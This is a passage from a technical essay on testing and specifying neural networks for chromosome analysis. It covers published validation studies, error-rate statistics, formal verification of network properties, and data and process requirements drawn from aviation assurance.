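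A laboratory that wants a good test set should probably use microarrays to find gains and losses, and probes or mapping to find rearrangements. Even then, an instrument can only show that a certain piece of DNA is missing. People still have to decide whether a missing piece of that size makes the chromosome faulty.

### Results from recent systems

Three recent papers show how developers test chromosome software. *An Inclusive Foundation Model for Generalizable Cytogenetics in Precision Oncology* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes CHROMA, a network trained on 84,471 specimens. *DeepKaryo-Check* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at a single Chinese hospital with images from 461 patients. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence-assisted karyotyping on peripheral blood* (Zhu, Chau and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of software from the company Diagens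 on 100 blood samples from one hospital.

Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of normal cases that it passes.

| Publication | Wrong number of chromosomes | Structural faults | Normal cases | Where the test cases came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | AUC 0.959 for chromosome 7 and 0.966 for chromosome 21 | 92.8% accuracy on rare unstable types | Not comparable | Held out from the developers' own collection |
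| Li and colleagues | 246 of 260 images flagged | 13 of 16 patients flagged | 249 of 260 images and 29 of 29 patients passed | The hospital that supplied the training data |
| Zhu and colleagues, software alone | 49 of 50 abnormal samples flagged, both kinds together | See previous column | 22 of 50 samples passed | One hospital, with a company's software |

Yang and colleagues first trained CHROMA without labels, by hiding parts of about 4 million chromosome images and having the network learn to fill them in. They then used labelled images for each kind of fault, including 1,706 chromosomes with rare abnormalities such as rings and fragments. They obtained labels with a "human-in-the-loop" strategy, which usually means that software proposes labels and people correct them. If so, their judgements were not fully independent of the software, because people easily accept plausible suggestions.

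CHROMA can also pass doubtful images to a specialist instead of classifying them. Its accuracy on the rare abnormal types then rose from 92.8% to 99.7%. This is useful, but the second figure covers only the images it classified. A network can nearly always improve such a figure by passing on more images, so a laboratory would also need to know how many its specialists have to examine.

Li and colleagues took both their training and test labels from the hospital's routine diagnoses, so their test has the circularity described above. The images add to the problem because staff had already separated the chromosomes, identified them and arranged them in pairs. An image from a patient with Down syndrome would normally show three chromosomes in the place for number 21, so the software did not have to find the extra one among scattered chromosomes.

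The test of number faults may also not have been fully independent. The whole collection contained 260 images with a wrong number of chromosomes, and so did the test set. This could be legitimate if the software learned to count from normal images only, but otherwise the developers must have used some of the test images before the test. For the structural faults, Li and colleagues state that they kept all images from each patient on the same side of the split, which is the right precaution.

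The Hong Kong test comes closest to what a new customer would want to know. The software alone flagged 49 of the 50 abnormal samples, but also 28 of the 50 normal ones, often because it had mistaken debris for a chromosome. After technologists had corrected its output, the sensitivity was still 98% and the specificity had risen from 44% to 96%. (Zhu and colleagues also write that the corrected results agreed completely with the conventional ones, which does not fit the 97% accuracy in their table.)

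The 98% for the software alone may overstate how well it detects faults. Zhu and colleagues give three examples of rearrangements that the software missed. If all three came from the 50 abnormal samples, the software must have flagged at least two of those samples for some other reason, perhaps debris. Those patients would then count as correctly identified even though the software had missed their rearrangements.

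Half of the samples in the Hong Kong test were abnormal, far more than in most laboratories. If only 5% of samples were abnormal and the corrected rates of 98% and 96% still held, a laboratory testing 1,000 samples would flag 49 of the 50 abnormal ones and 38 of the 950 normal ones. Only 56% of the flagged samples would then be abnormal, compared with 96% in the Hong Kong test.

Automated systems are generally weakest at detecting structural faults. *Tokensome* (2024) cites an earlier system that was more than 99% accurate in counting chromosomes but only 75% accurate in detecting structural abnormalities. Rosenblum, Holmes and Taghiyev (2025), in *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence-Guided Karyotyping*, reviewed four commercial products and found limited data on how two of them classify abnormal chromosomes. Their laboratory validated one product on 300 cells from 15 patients, all normal,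 because the software was limited in classifying abnormal chromosomes and technologists would correct it by hand. This test was reasonable for a program that only arranges chromosomes, but it cannot measure sensitivity to faults.

Readers also have to check what each percentage measures. *Karyotype AI for Precision Oncology* (2022) reports more than 99.3% accuracy in identifying single chromosomes. A cell has 46 chromosomes, so if the errors were independent, 99.3% accuracy per chromosome would mean identifying all 46 correctly in only about 72% of cells. Software can do better by using the fact that chromosomes come in pairs, but the error rates per chromosome, per cell and per patient can still differ greatly.

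### What a clean test result proves

Let ε be the network's true error rate, and suppose that testers draw n independent cases at random from the population in which the laboratory will use the network. The chance that they see no errors at all is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the formula for overlooking mosaicism, with errors in place of abnormal cells. If the chance is below 5%, the testers can rule out an error rate of ε with 95% confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

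ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Testers need about 30,000 cases without an error to show that a network makes at most one error in 10,000 cases. If they find one error, they need about 47,000 cases in total. A laboratory that receives 5,000 samples a year would take six years to collect 30,000.

The labels must also be more accurate than the network. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 cases. Experts can re-examine every case where the network and the label disagree, and correct any wrong labels. But if they re-examine only those cases, they will miss the ones where the network and the label make the same mistake, as with the overlooked deletion, so their corrections can only raise the network's measured accuracy.

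The cases must also be independent. In Li and colleagues' collection, the 260 images showing a wrong number of chromosomes came from 58 patients. Images from one patient share the same fault and usually the same slide, so the 260 images carry less information than they would if each came from a different person.

For the most demanding applications, testing alone cannot feasibly show that a system is reliable enough. In Paven's example, showing that a system has at most one major failure per 100 million hours would require 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years. The same limit applies to conventional software, as Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. But assessors of conventional software can also check the code against its specification.

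Engineers can reach lower rates by combining several systems. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They estimated a single network's error rate from tests, with an upper confidence limit, and then calculated the effect of redundancy. For trains at up to 120 km/h, they found that three subsystems that must agree, each with two channels, would have less than one hazardous failure in 10 million hours.

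The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If the channels are two networks that each make one error in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same case only once in a million. Two chromosome networks trained on the same analysts' labels would not fail independently, because both would have learned to overlook the same deletion.

### Rare faults

A network can have a low overall error rate and still miss every case of a rare fault. If a fault occurs in one sample out of 5,000, a test set of 50,000 samples will contain about ten examples of it. Missing all ten would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate, so hardly anyone would notice the failure from that figure.

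If the network recognises all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients. A network with a sensitivity of 74% would have a 5% chance of getting ten out of ten, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05, so the testers can claim only that the sensitivity is at least about 74%. To claim at least 99%, they would need 299 examples without a miss, and would have to collect about 1.5 million ordinary samples to find that many.

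The same arithmetic applies to the published results. The test by Li and colleagues detected 13 out of 16 patients, which supports a sensitivity of at least about 58%. It also classified all 29 normal patients correctly, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 10%. Even the result of 49 out of 50 in Hong Kong supports a rate of only about 91% or more.

Searching the archives of many laboratories is the most practical way to find rare faults, and developers should do it. But the archives list only the faults that somebody recognised at the time, so a test set built from them will contain too many obvious examples and too few of the subtle ones that analysts tend to miss.

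### Repeated testing and PAC bounds

The rule of three applies to a single network that the developers chose before they looked at the test set. If they try 20 networks on the same test set and keep one that made no errors, they have given luck 20 chances. The bound for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, given earlier for a learner that chooses among N rules, covers this case. To keep N·(1 − ε)ⁿ below 0.05, the testers need approximately

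n = (3 + ln N) / ε

With N = 1 this is the rule of three. With N = 20 it is 6/ε, so the developers need about 60,000 error-free cases instead of the 30,000 needed for one network. The correction is useful, and the increase is modest because the required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of N.

Developers would need an impractical number of examples if they applied the formula to training itself. A network with a million 32-bit weights can take 2 to the power of 32 million different forms. To guarantee an error rate of 1% from its training examples alone, developers would need about 2.2 billion of them. In practice, networks learn well from far fewer examples, and researchers have found much tighter bounds, but it is simpler for a laboratory to keep a fresh test set and use it once.

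Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. According to *Limitations of tests*, a guide from Nottingham University Hospitals, a laboratory could detect an abnormality in a patient's blood sample but not in a prenatal sample from the same patient, because blood gives the finest bands. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only blood from adults with reproductive problems, so a prenatal clinic should not rely on their figures.

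### The comparison with other diagnostic tests

Medicine accepts many tests because of such statistics, without a rule that explains every result, including some tests on which experts often disagree. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites a study of almost 5,000 slides in which agreement on mild abnormalities had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In another study, four American laboratories with similar patients classified between 3.8% and 9.9% of slides as abnormal. Cervical screening has nevertheless prevented many deaths. Analysts in a chromosome laboratory have no formula for recognising a missing band either, so it may seem unfair to demand one from a network.

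This is a good argument that a network can be acceptable without a specification. An error rate can also be an exact requirement, for example a sensitivity of at least 98% and a specificity of at least 96% for adult blood samples at 550 bands, with a microarray and fluorescent probes as the reference standard. Reviewers can discuss whether 98% sensitivity is enough, and testers can check whether the network achieves it.

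But the requirement describes a large group of verdicts and does not determine the right output for any single image, so it is not even a partial specification in the sense used here. Suppose one network misses 2% of faulty samples, scattered among the blurred images, and another misses every case of one deletion that accounts for 2% of the faults. Both have a sensitivity of 98%, but the second would never detect the fault in a family with that deletion. The laboratory could set a separate target for each fault, but would then need about 300 examples of each to support a claim of 99% sensitivity.

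Doctors tend to know both the error rate of a conventional test and why it works. A fluorescent probe, for example, sticks to DNA with a matching sequence, so doctors have reason to expect it to work in another hospital, and chemists can predict what would make it fail. The evidence that a network works consists mostly of test results, so a laboratory should retest the network when it changes its stain or camera. The difference is one of degree, since doctors also use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

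Regulators approve a diagnostic test for a particular use, often with a second test to confirm the result. The corrected figures from Hong Kong also apply only to a particular use, because they measure the software together with technologists who reviewed about 15 karyotypes per patient. If busy technologists began to accept the software's output without checking it closely, those figures would no longer apply, even though the network had not changed.

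## Writing down properties the network must have

Laboratory staff who cannot write a rule for "faulty" can still write down conditions that any correct network must meet. For instance, rotating a photograph does not change the patient's chromosomes, so the network should classify the rotated photograph the same way. Such a condition is a partial specification because it specifies the correct output, or a relation between outputs, for only some inputs. Reviewers can examine it before anyone trains a network.

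In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. They sort the properties that researchers have stated for networks into ten kinds, some of which concern the training algorithm or the test suite. The kinds that matter most for chromosomes are robustness, invariance, monotonicity and relations between outputs.

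### Robustness and the small inversion

A network is robust around an image x if it gives the same verdict, f(x), to every image x′ within a distance r:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

The motive is sensible because no analyst would change a diagnosis over a little camera noise. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) calls this a local property and notes that a guarantee for one test image does not extend to the others. A global version would have to hold around every possible image. No useful chromosome network could satisfy it, because the verdict has to change at some step as a band fades, as in the earlier example.

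Even for a single image, someone has to choose r and a way of measuring distance, and there may be no good choice. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a small inversion might swap a dark band with the light band next to it. If each band covers 45 pixels and they differ by 0.5 in brightness, the inversion changes 90 of the 10,000 pixels. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, here √(90 × 0.5²) ≈ 4.7. Darkening the whole image by a barely noticeable 0.05 gives √(10,000 × 0.05²) = 5. A radius large enough to include the harmless darkening therefore also includes the inversion, so the network would be required to ignore both.

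Researchers more often measure distance by the largest change in any single pixel. This measure separates the two cases here (0.5 against 0.05), but not always. If one slide is 0.2 darker than another, and a faint band differs from its neighbour by only 0.15, a radius large enough to cover the difference in stain will again cover the fault too. ISO/IEC recommends such properties for domains where the expected behaviour has some regularity. The border between a normal and an abnormal band pattern is a poor candidate for them.

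### Invariance under a harmless change

An invariance property names a harmless change T and requires

f(T(x)) = f(x)

however many pixels T alters. Rotation is the obvious example. A quarter turn only moves pixels around, and developers can make the property hold by construction: they run the network on all four quarter turns of an image and average the four probabilities. A turn of 5 degrees is messier, because the software has to calculate new pixel values from the old ones and may blur a thin band. The written property then has to name the method of calculation as well as the angle.

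The rotation must also apply to the chromosome as a whole, because a network that ignored the rotation of individual parts too could not detect inversions.

Testers can check an invariance without labels. If the network calls a chromosome normal when it is upright and faulty when it lies on its side, one of the verdicts must be wrong, although the test does not show which. If the verdicts agree, both may still be wrong.

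### Monotonicity and its exceptions

A monotonic network never lowers its output when the input moves up some stated order:

x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Seshia and colleagues give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in income. If the network approves the one with the lower income, it should approve the other too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. One property requires the estimate to respond monotonically when the readings shift by 5% to 20%.

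Images have no natural order, unlike incomes or sensor readings, so the laboratory would have to define one through the fault. For example, it seems right to require that a larger deletion never gets a lower probability of a fault than a smaller one it contains. But if the doctor wants to know whether the patient has lost any DNA, it would be a mistake to require that a cell with more rearranged chromosomes never gets a lower score. A carrier of a balanced translocation has two rearranged chromosomes and no loss, whereas a child who inherits only one of them has an imbalance of DNA.

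### The rule that chromosomes come in pairs

Suppose that the network names every chromosome in the cell, and let nₖ be the number of chromosomes it assigns to pair k. The textbook rule is

n₁ = n₂ = … = n₂₂ = 2

plus two sex chromosomes. Developers have a good reason to want this rule, because it corrects many errors. Chromosomes 21 and 22 are similar in size, so if the network finds three of one and one of the other, it has probably misread one of them.

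But software that enforces the rule would have to mislabel the extra chromosome 21 in Down syndrome or discard it as debris, hiding the abnormality the laboratory is looking for. Turning the rule into a preference reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the image favours "third copy of 21" over "debris" by 20 to 1, but the developers have set the odds against any extra chromosome at 1,000 to 1. The software will then rate "debris" as 50 times more likely.

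A safer relation compares the network's outputs with each other. For example, if the network counts three copies of chromosome 21, it must not report the cell as normal. This rule holds for every cell, and a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it, but it doesn't prevent the network from miscounting.

### How a verifier proves a property

A tester can check robustness on a thousand images within the radius, but cannot try every image because there are far too many. A verifier covers them all at once by calculating, layer by layer, the limits on each node's output.

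Take a tiny network that compares the brightness at the same place on the two chromosomes of a pair, a and b. It has two hidden nodes,

h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a)

and one output,

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.2

A positive y means "faulty", so the network reports a fault when the two values, a and b, differ by more than 0.2. Suppose both are 0.5 and each may change by up to 0.06. Then a − b lies between −0.12 and 0.12, and each hidden node lies between 0 and 0.12. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.2 = 0.04. Since 0.04 is positive, the verifier has not yet proved that the verdict stays "normal".

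In fact it always does, because one of the hidden nodes is always zero and they can never both reach 0.12. The calculation lost this connection by treating the nodes separately. The best current tools preserve much of it by bounding each node with a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number. When z lies between −0.12 and 0.12, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 0.12)/2. Applying this to both nodes gives

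h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a − b + 0.12)/2 + (b − a + 0.12)/2 = 0.12

so y is at most −0.08, which proves the property.

In a network with many layers, even linear limits become loose. The tool then splits the problem into cases, such as a ≥ b and a < b, and bounds each one separately. With n undecided nodes there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so the tool may run out of time. ISO/IEC therefore lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

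Invariance and monotonicity properties compare two runs of the network, so the verifier has to bound two copies of it together. This was awkward until recently because the standard file format for verification problems could not express a property that uses the same network twice.

### What current verifiers can handle

The new version of the format can, and most teams in the latest annual competition for verifiers were able to use it, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of the first ACAS Xu proofs took days, whereas the organisers now allow about two minutes for each.

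The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks. Almost a third of the problems come from one set on classifying sentences, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, appears in only 18 problems. The participants also voted on which sets to include in the main track. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, settled 46% of the problems.

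For images, a more informative measure is how often a network is both right and provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report this for networks that classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. They allow every pixel to change at once, by up to a set share of the full brightness range.

| Photographs | Allowed change | Correct | Correct and provably robust |
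|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.4% | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The developers had trained these networks to be provably robust, which made them less accurate. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The loss of accuracy might be smaller for chromosome images, which are simpler than photographs, but no laboratory would accept a network that misreads one image in six in exchange for a proof about changes of 0.8%.

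Rotation is even harder. One set of problems concerns a camera that moves slightly indoors, turning by, for example, 0.00025 degrees, and specifies the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can take during the movement. ISO/IEC's example of a rotation property uses 5 degrees, which is 20,000 times as much. If a chromosome turned by 5 degrees, its bands would sweep across many pixels. Brightness limits set for each pixel would then allow images with many different band patterns, including faulty ones, so a good network should fail the test.

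Users also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which its team created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and gave none. The true numbers may be higher, because the organisers can usually catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. They hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

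### Tolerance measured in people

All these proofs take the radius as given. Hu, Salay and colleagues propose measuring it in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They argue that if people can still recognise something in a degraded image, a network should too.

They first define the visual change between an image and its degraded version. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus an established measure of how much visual information survives. Let A₀ be the network's accuracy on the original images, and A(t) its accuracy on degraded images whose visual change is at most t. The requirement is

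A(t) ≥ A₀

where t is the point at which people's own accuracy begins to drop. A second requirement compares the network's verdicts before and after the degradation, and needs no labels.

To find t, the researchers recruited about 2,000 people online. The participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. Each image was degraded in one of eight ways, including blur, noise and artificial frost. For frost, t was 0.84.

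Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Failure alone is not strong evidence that a network falls short, because one that exactly matched its target would fail about 95% of the time. One network, ResNet-50, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the loss could easily be due to chance. Some other failures were clearly real, such as one classifier's drop in accuracy on low-resolution images from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

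This approach replaces trust in a data set with trust in the participants' eyesight and in the formula for visual change. Reviewers can inspect both, and anyone who doubts the value of t can repeat the experiment. But the values do not apply to other kinds of image. For frost, t fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers switched to the low-resolution collection, so a chromosome laboratory would have to test its own analysts. For each kind of degradation, Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 judgements of degraded images and 5,000 of the originals. At one minute per judgement, analysts would need about 167 hours to make those 10,000 judgements for each kind of degradation.

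The laboratory would also need a separate value of t for each kind of fault, because analysts can count 47 chromosomes in an image that is much too blurred to show a missing band.

A more basic weakness is that both requirements compare the network's answers only with each other. A network that calls every chromosome normal would meet them, because degrading the images never changes its answer. Developers can use the method to specify how much image degradation a correct verdict should withstand, but they need another way to establish which verdict is correct.

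### Properties of a simulated chromosome

A simulator can supply the right answer, because whoever runs it decides what to draw. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, therefore propose to state properties over a simulator's settings instead of over pixels. Let s be a list of settings and g(s) the image that the simulator draws from them. The network f must satisfy

Φ(s, f(g(s))) for every s

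where Φ is the relation that should hold between the settings and the network's output. For an automated car, s might include the number and positions of pedestrians, and Φ might require the car to avoid all of them.

For chromosomes, s could record which bands are missing, how the chromosome bends, how dark the stain is and how blurred the image is. The property might be that the network outputs "faulty" whenever the drawn chromosome lacks a band, for every bend, stain and blur within stated limits. This is the closest of the properties here to the motor's control law, because it covers images that nobody has drawn yet and s determines the right answer without an analyst.

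Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest checking perception separately from decisions. A network p looks at the image and has to recover the settings to within a tolerance ε:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

It may be impossible to make ε small. If two lists of settings, s₁ and s₂, produce the same image, the network gives the same answer for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between s₁ and s₂. For example, a simulator can easily delete a piece of DNA too small to show under a microscope, so the laboratory would first have to decide which deletions are visible, and would probably ask its analysts.

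The evidence for this approach is thin. The only example in *CAMUS* consists of a short script and a small network. The script draws white pixels, representing obstacles, on a black background, and the network must give a warning when any of them lies in the lower half of the image. The paper announces a proof for this example but postpones the results to a later version. It also leaves realistic simulators to future work, because a verifier has to analyse the simulator together with the network.

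Some of the competition's problems avoid this obstacle by replacing the simulator with a second network that generates images. Kaulen and colleagues describe one such problem, in which an aircraft uses a camera to taxi. The generator and the controller form a single network with only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. A verifier can cover ranges of four numbers much more easily than ranges of thousands of pixels. But the generator was also trained on examples, so the developers still rely on a data set.

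Reviewers have to trust that a hand-written simulator draws realistic images. Blur and camera noise are well understood, so simulating them is fairly safe. Drawing a missing band in a bent, unevenly stained chromosome is much harder, and the designers would have to copy its appearance from images that analysts had already judged. If the simulator left an unnaturally sharp edge wherever it removed a band, a network could learn to detect that edge. The network would then satisfy the property for every simulated image but miss real deletions.

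### Concepts read by a vision-language model

Another way to avoid writing rules about pixels is to let a second model interpret the words. A vision-language model, such as the MedCLIP network from the chest-drain study, learns from images paired with text. It turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for an image and a fitting description close together. Their similarity can serve as a score, c(x, phrase), for how well the phrase describes image x. A laboratory could then require, for some margin δ,

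c(x, "missing band") > c(x, "all bands present") + δ ⇒ f(x) = faulty

Any reviewer could understand this condition. To check it for a whole range of cases, engineers could fit a simple formula that converts the values in the chromosome network's last hidden layer into the vision-language model's numbers. They would then have to verify only the network's last step, a far smaller problem, but the result would depend on how well the formula fits.

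Here the laboratory has to trust the vision-language model's reading of "missing band". That model has no specification either, and the text it learned from probably contained few descriptions of chromosome bands. To check its scores, the laboratory would compare them with analysts' labels. If the scores were reliable, the laboratory could judge the chromosomes with the vision-language model and would hardly need the other network.

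The method looks more useful for concepts anyone can check at a glance, such as "dark stain" or "blurred image". A laboratory could require that the network's output not depend on these scores. This would address some of the shortcuts described earlier, but only those staff can put into words.

### How much of the task the properties settle

Robustness, invariance and monotonicity limit how a network's verdicts may differ from one another, but they do not determine any single verdict. They can be very useful when combined with labels.

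In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no questions, labels for 900 of the 1,024 sets of answers left 2¹²⁴ possible rules. Suppose reviewers agree that three of the questions, such as whether the chromosome is bent, must not affect the verdict. The 1,024 sets then fall into 128 groups of eight, and all eight members of a group must get the same verdict. A group remains undecided only if none of its members has a label. The 124 unlabelled sets can fill at most 15 such groups, so at most 2¹⁵ (32,768) rules are left. Without labels, the property would leave 2¹²⁸ rules.

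An invariance also resolves the smaller example of the dark and pale stains. If the reviewers write down that the stain must not matter, "a band is missing" is the only one of the four rules left.

Nobody can list every difference between real images that should not matter, but staff can list many of them, including rotation, position on the slide, stain and camera. These are worth writing down because doing so takes little effort and gives reviewers definite conditions to check. However, the list does not define which band patterns are faulty. Using a simulator or a vision-language model to decide that leaves the decision to the people who designed the drawings or wrote the captions. The laboratory still depends on its analysts' labels to identify faults, so how it collected those labels and what range of cases they cover matter a great deal.

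## Specifying the operating conditions, the data and the development process

Laboratory staff who cannot write a rule for "faulty" can still write exact requirements for the labels and the range of cases the labels must cover. They can also state which samples people may use the network on, how accurate it has to be, and who must check the work. Reviewers can read these requirements and object to them before anyone trains a network, as they could with the motor's control law.

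According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), designers of a conventional system write a functional specification for each component, whereas the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. This specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. The National Academies therefore want designers to specify how many examples there must be and how they must vary.

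### The operating domain

Developers first state the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a learned component's operating domain as a description of the inputs for which engineers design its behaviour. The description lists parameters and their permitted values. For a driver assistance system, the parameters might be the type of road, the time of day and the weather. For a chromosome network, they would include the type of specimen, the stain, the camera and the number of visible bands.

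A narrow domain makes the rest of the work easier. If the laboratory restricts the network to adult blood, the developers need no prenatal examples, and nobody can use their results to justify prenatal testing. But analysts then have to examine the excluded samples themselves, and these may well be the difficult ones.

Listing the parameters is easiest when the inputs are physical quantities. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out processes for specifying a domain and demonstrates them on collision avoidance. Distance, direction and speed describe an encounter between two aircraft almost completely, but no similar list describes an image of a chromosome.

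Somebody also has to notice when a sample is outside the domain. Staff can read the specimen type from the request form, but they need judgement to count the bands. Developers could train a second network to recognise unsuitable images. For this, the National Academies suggest "surrounding" the domain with examples of all the ways an input could leave it. The second network would also make mistakes, and it would depend on another collection of examples.

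A system can encounter something new even inside its domain. A car on a permitted road may come across an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and a laboratory may receive an adult blood sample with a chromosome rearrangement that nobody has described.

### Four requirements on the data

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety argument for a learned component. Developers who follow it write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data.

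Relevant data come from the operating domain. For the chromosome network, every image might have to show a cultured blood cell from an adult, photographed with a type of camera the laboratory uses. Images of tumour cells would not qualify.

Complete data cover the variation within the domain. Suppose the developers list five laboratories, three strengths of stain, four grades of resolution and 20 kinds of fault. These make 5 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 1,200 combinations, and 300 patients for each would mean 360,000 patients, many of them with rare faults. The developers could instead require only that every pair of values from different lists occur together in the data. That takes at least 100 combinations, because each of the 20 faults must occur at each of the five laboratories. The network might still fail on a combination of three values, such as a small deletion in a pale, coarse image.

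Accurate data have correct labels. In the AMLAS example of detecting pedestrians, a person labels each pedestrian by drawing a box, which must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. A second person can check this with a ruler. A similar requirement for chromosomes is that every chromosome with a missing band must have the label "faulty", but to check this the second person needs the same trained judgement as the first.

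Balance concerns how often each kind of case occurs. The obvious check takes one parameter at a time, and it can miss a serious problem:

| Laboratory | Stain | Label of every image |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dark | Faulty |
| A | Pale | Normal |
| B | Dark | Normal |
| B | Pale | Faulty |

If each row has the same number of images, half the images from each laboratory are faulty, as are half the images with each stain. A reviewer who checks the two parameters separately will find both balanced. But a network could get every label right from the combination of laboratory and stain, without using the bands. So the reviewer also has to check combinations of parameters, of which there are far more.

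Agogino and colleagues have a slightly different list, in which the data must be representative instead of balanced. The two can conflict. In a representative collection, rare faults are rare, so the network sees few of them. In a balanced one, developers deliberately include more, which distorts the network's probabilities. Suppose half of the training images are faulty and the network gives a new image a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of the images in routine work are faulty, and the images otherwise look alike, the correct odds are

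9 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47

This is a probability of about 0.32. A laboratory that reports a fault when the probability is above 0.5 would report one for this image if it used the uncorrected figure, but not if it used the corrected one.

Developers can resolve the conflict by specifying separate datasets. The National Academies recommend setting aside data for calibration, which means adjusting the predicted probabilities until they match the observed frequencies. These data should resemble the cases in use as closely as possible, but a comparatively small amount is enough.

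### Targets for each condition

A low average error can hide failures on rare cases, so the National Academies propose dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. Designers can set stricter targets for scenarios where errors would do more harm.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) show why separate targets matter in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They examine a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. "DAL A" is the strictest design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. A small network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and the angle of its nose. Other researchers had trained the network on flight simulator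 images of a single runway. The error in the table is the mean squared error, summed over the two outputs.

| Light | Training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 2.7 |
| Night | 45,118 | 15.7 |

The training data are almost evenly balanced across conditions, with slightly more images for night than for the others. Yet the error at night is nearly five times the average of the other three conditions. The error over all the test images is about 6.4, so the network would have met a single target of 7 despite its poor performance at night. Requiring equal numbers of images therefore does not ensure equal performance.

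Designers can estimate how much more data they need from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. If a chromosome network's error rate falls from 4% with 1,000 images to 2% with 4,000, and each further halving also takes four times as many images, it would reach 1% with 16,000 and 0.1% with 1.6 million. Wrong labels would probably stop the measured error from falling long before that. If the curve for night landings is already flat, more images of the same kind won't help, and the designers have to improve the camera or remove night from the operating domain.

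### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They write requirements and designs on the way down the left side, build the system at the bottom, and test it against those requirements on the way up the right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, added a second V for data and training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting W. The table below lists its steps and, in the last column, possible reviewers for each step's product in a chromosome project.

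| Step | What it produces | Possible reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Requirements for the system and its learned component, including the operating domain | Cytogeneticists, doctors and safety engineers |
| Data management | Labelled training, validation and test sets | Cytogeneticists from another laboratory, and data specialists |
| Learning process management | A plan with the measures of success, the candidate networks and the rule for choosing among them | Machine-learning specialists |
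| Model training | One trained network | Nobody, by reading it |
| Learning process verification | Results on the test set, with known failures | Statisticians and safety engineers |
| Model implementation | The network in the form that runs on the laboratory's computers | Software engineers |
| Inference model verification and integration | Evidence that this version is still accurate and fast enough | Software testers |
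| Independent data and learning verification | Confirmation that the data met their requirements and that the developers used them correctly | A separate team |
| Requirements verification | Evidence that the whole system meets its requirements | The laboratory and the certifier |

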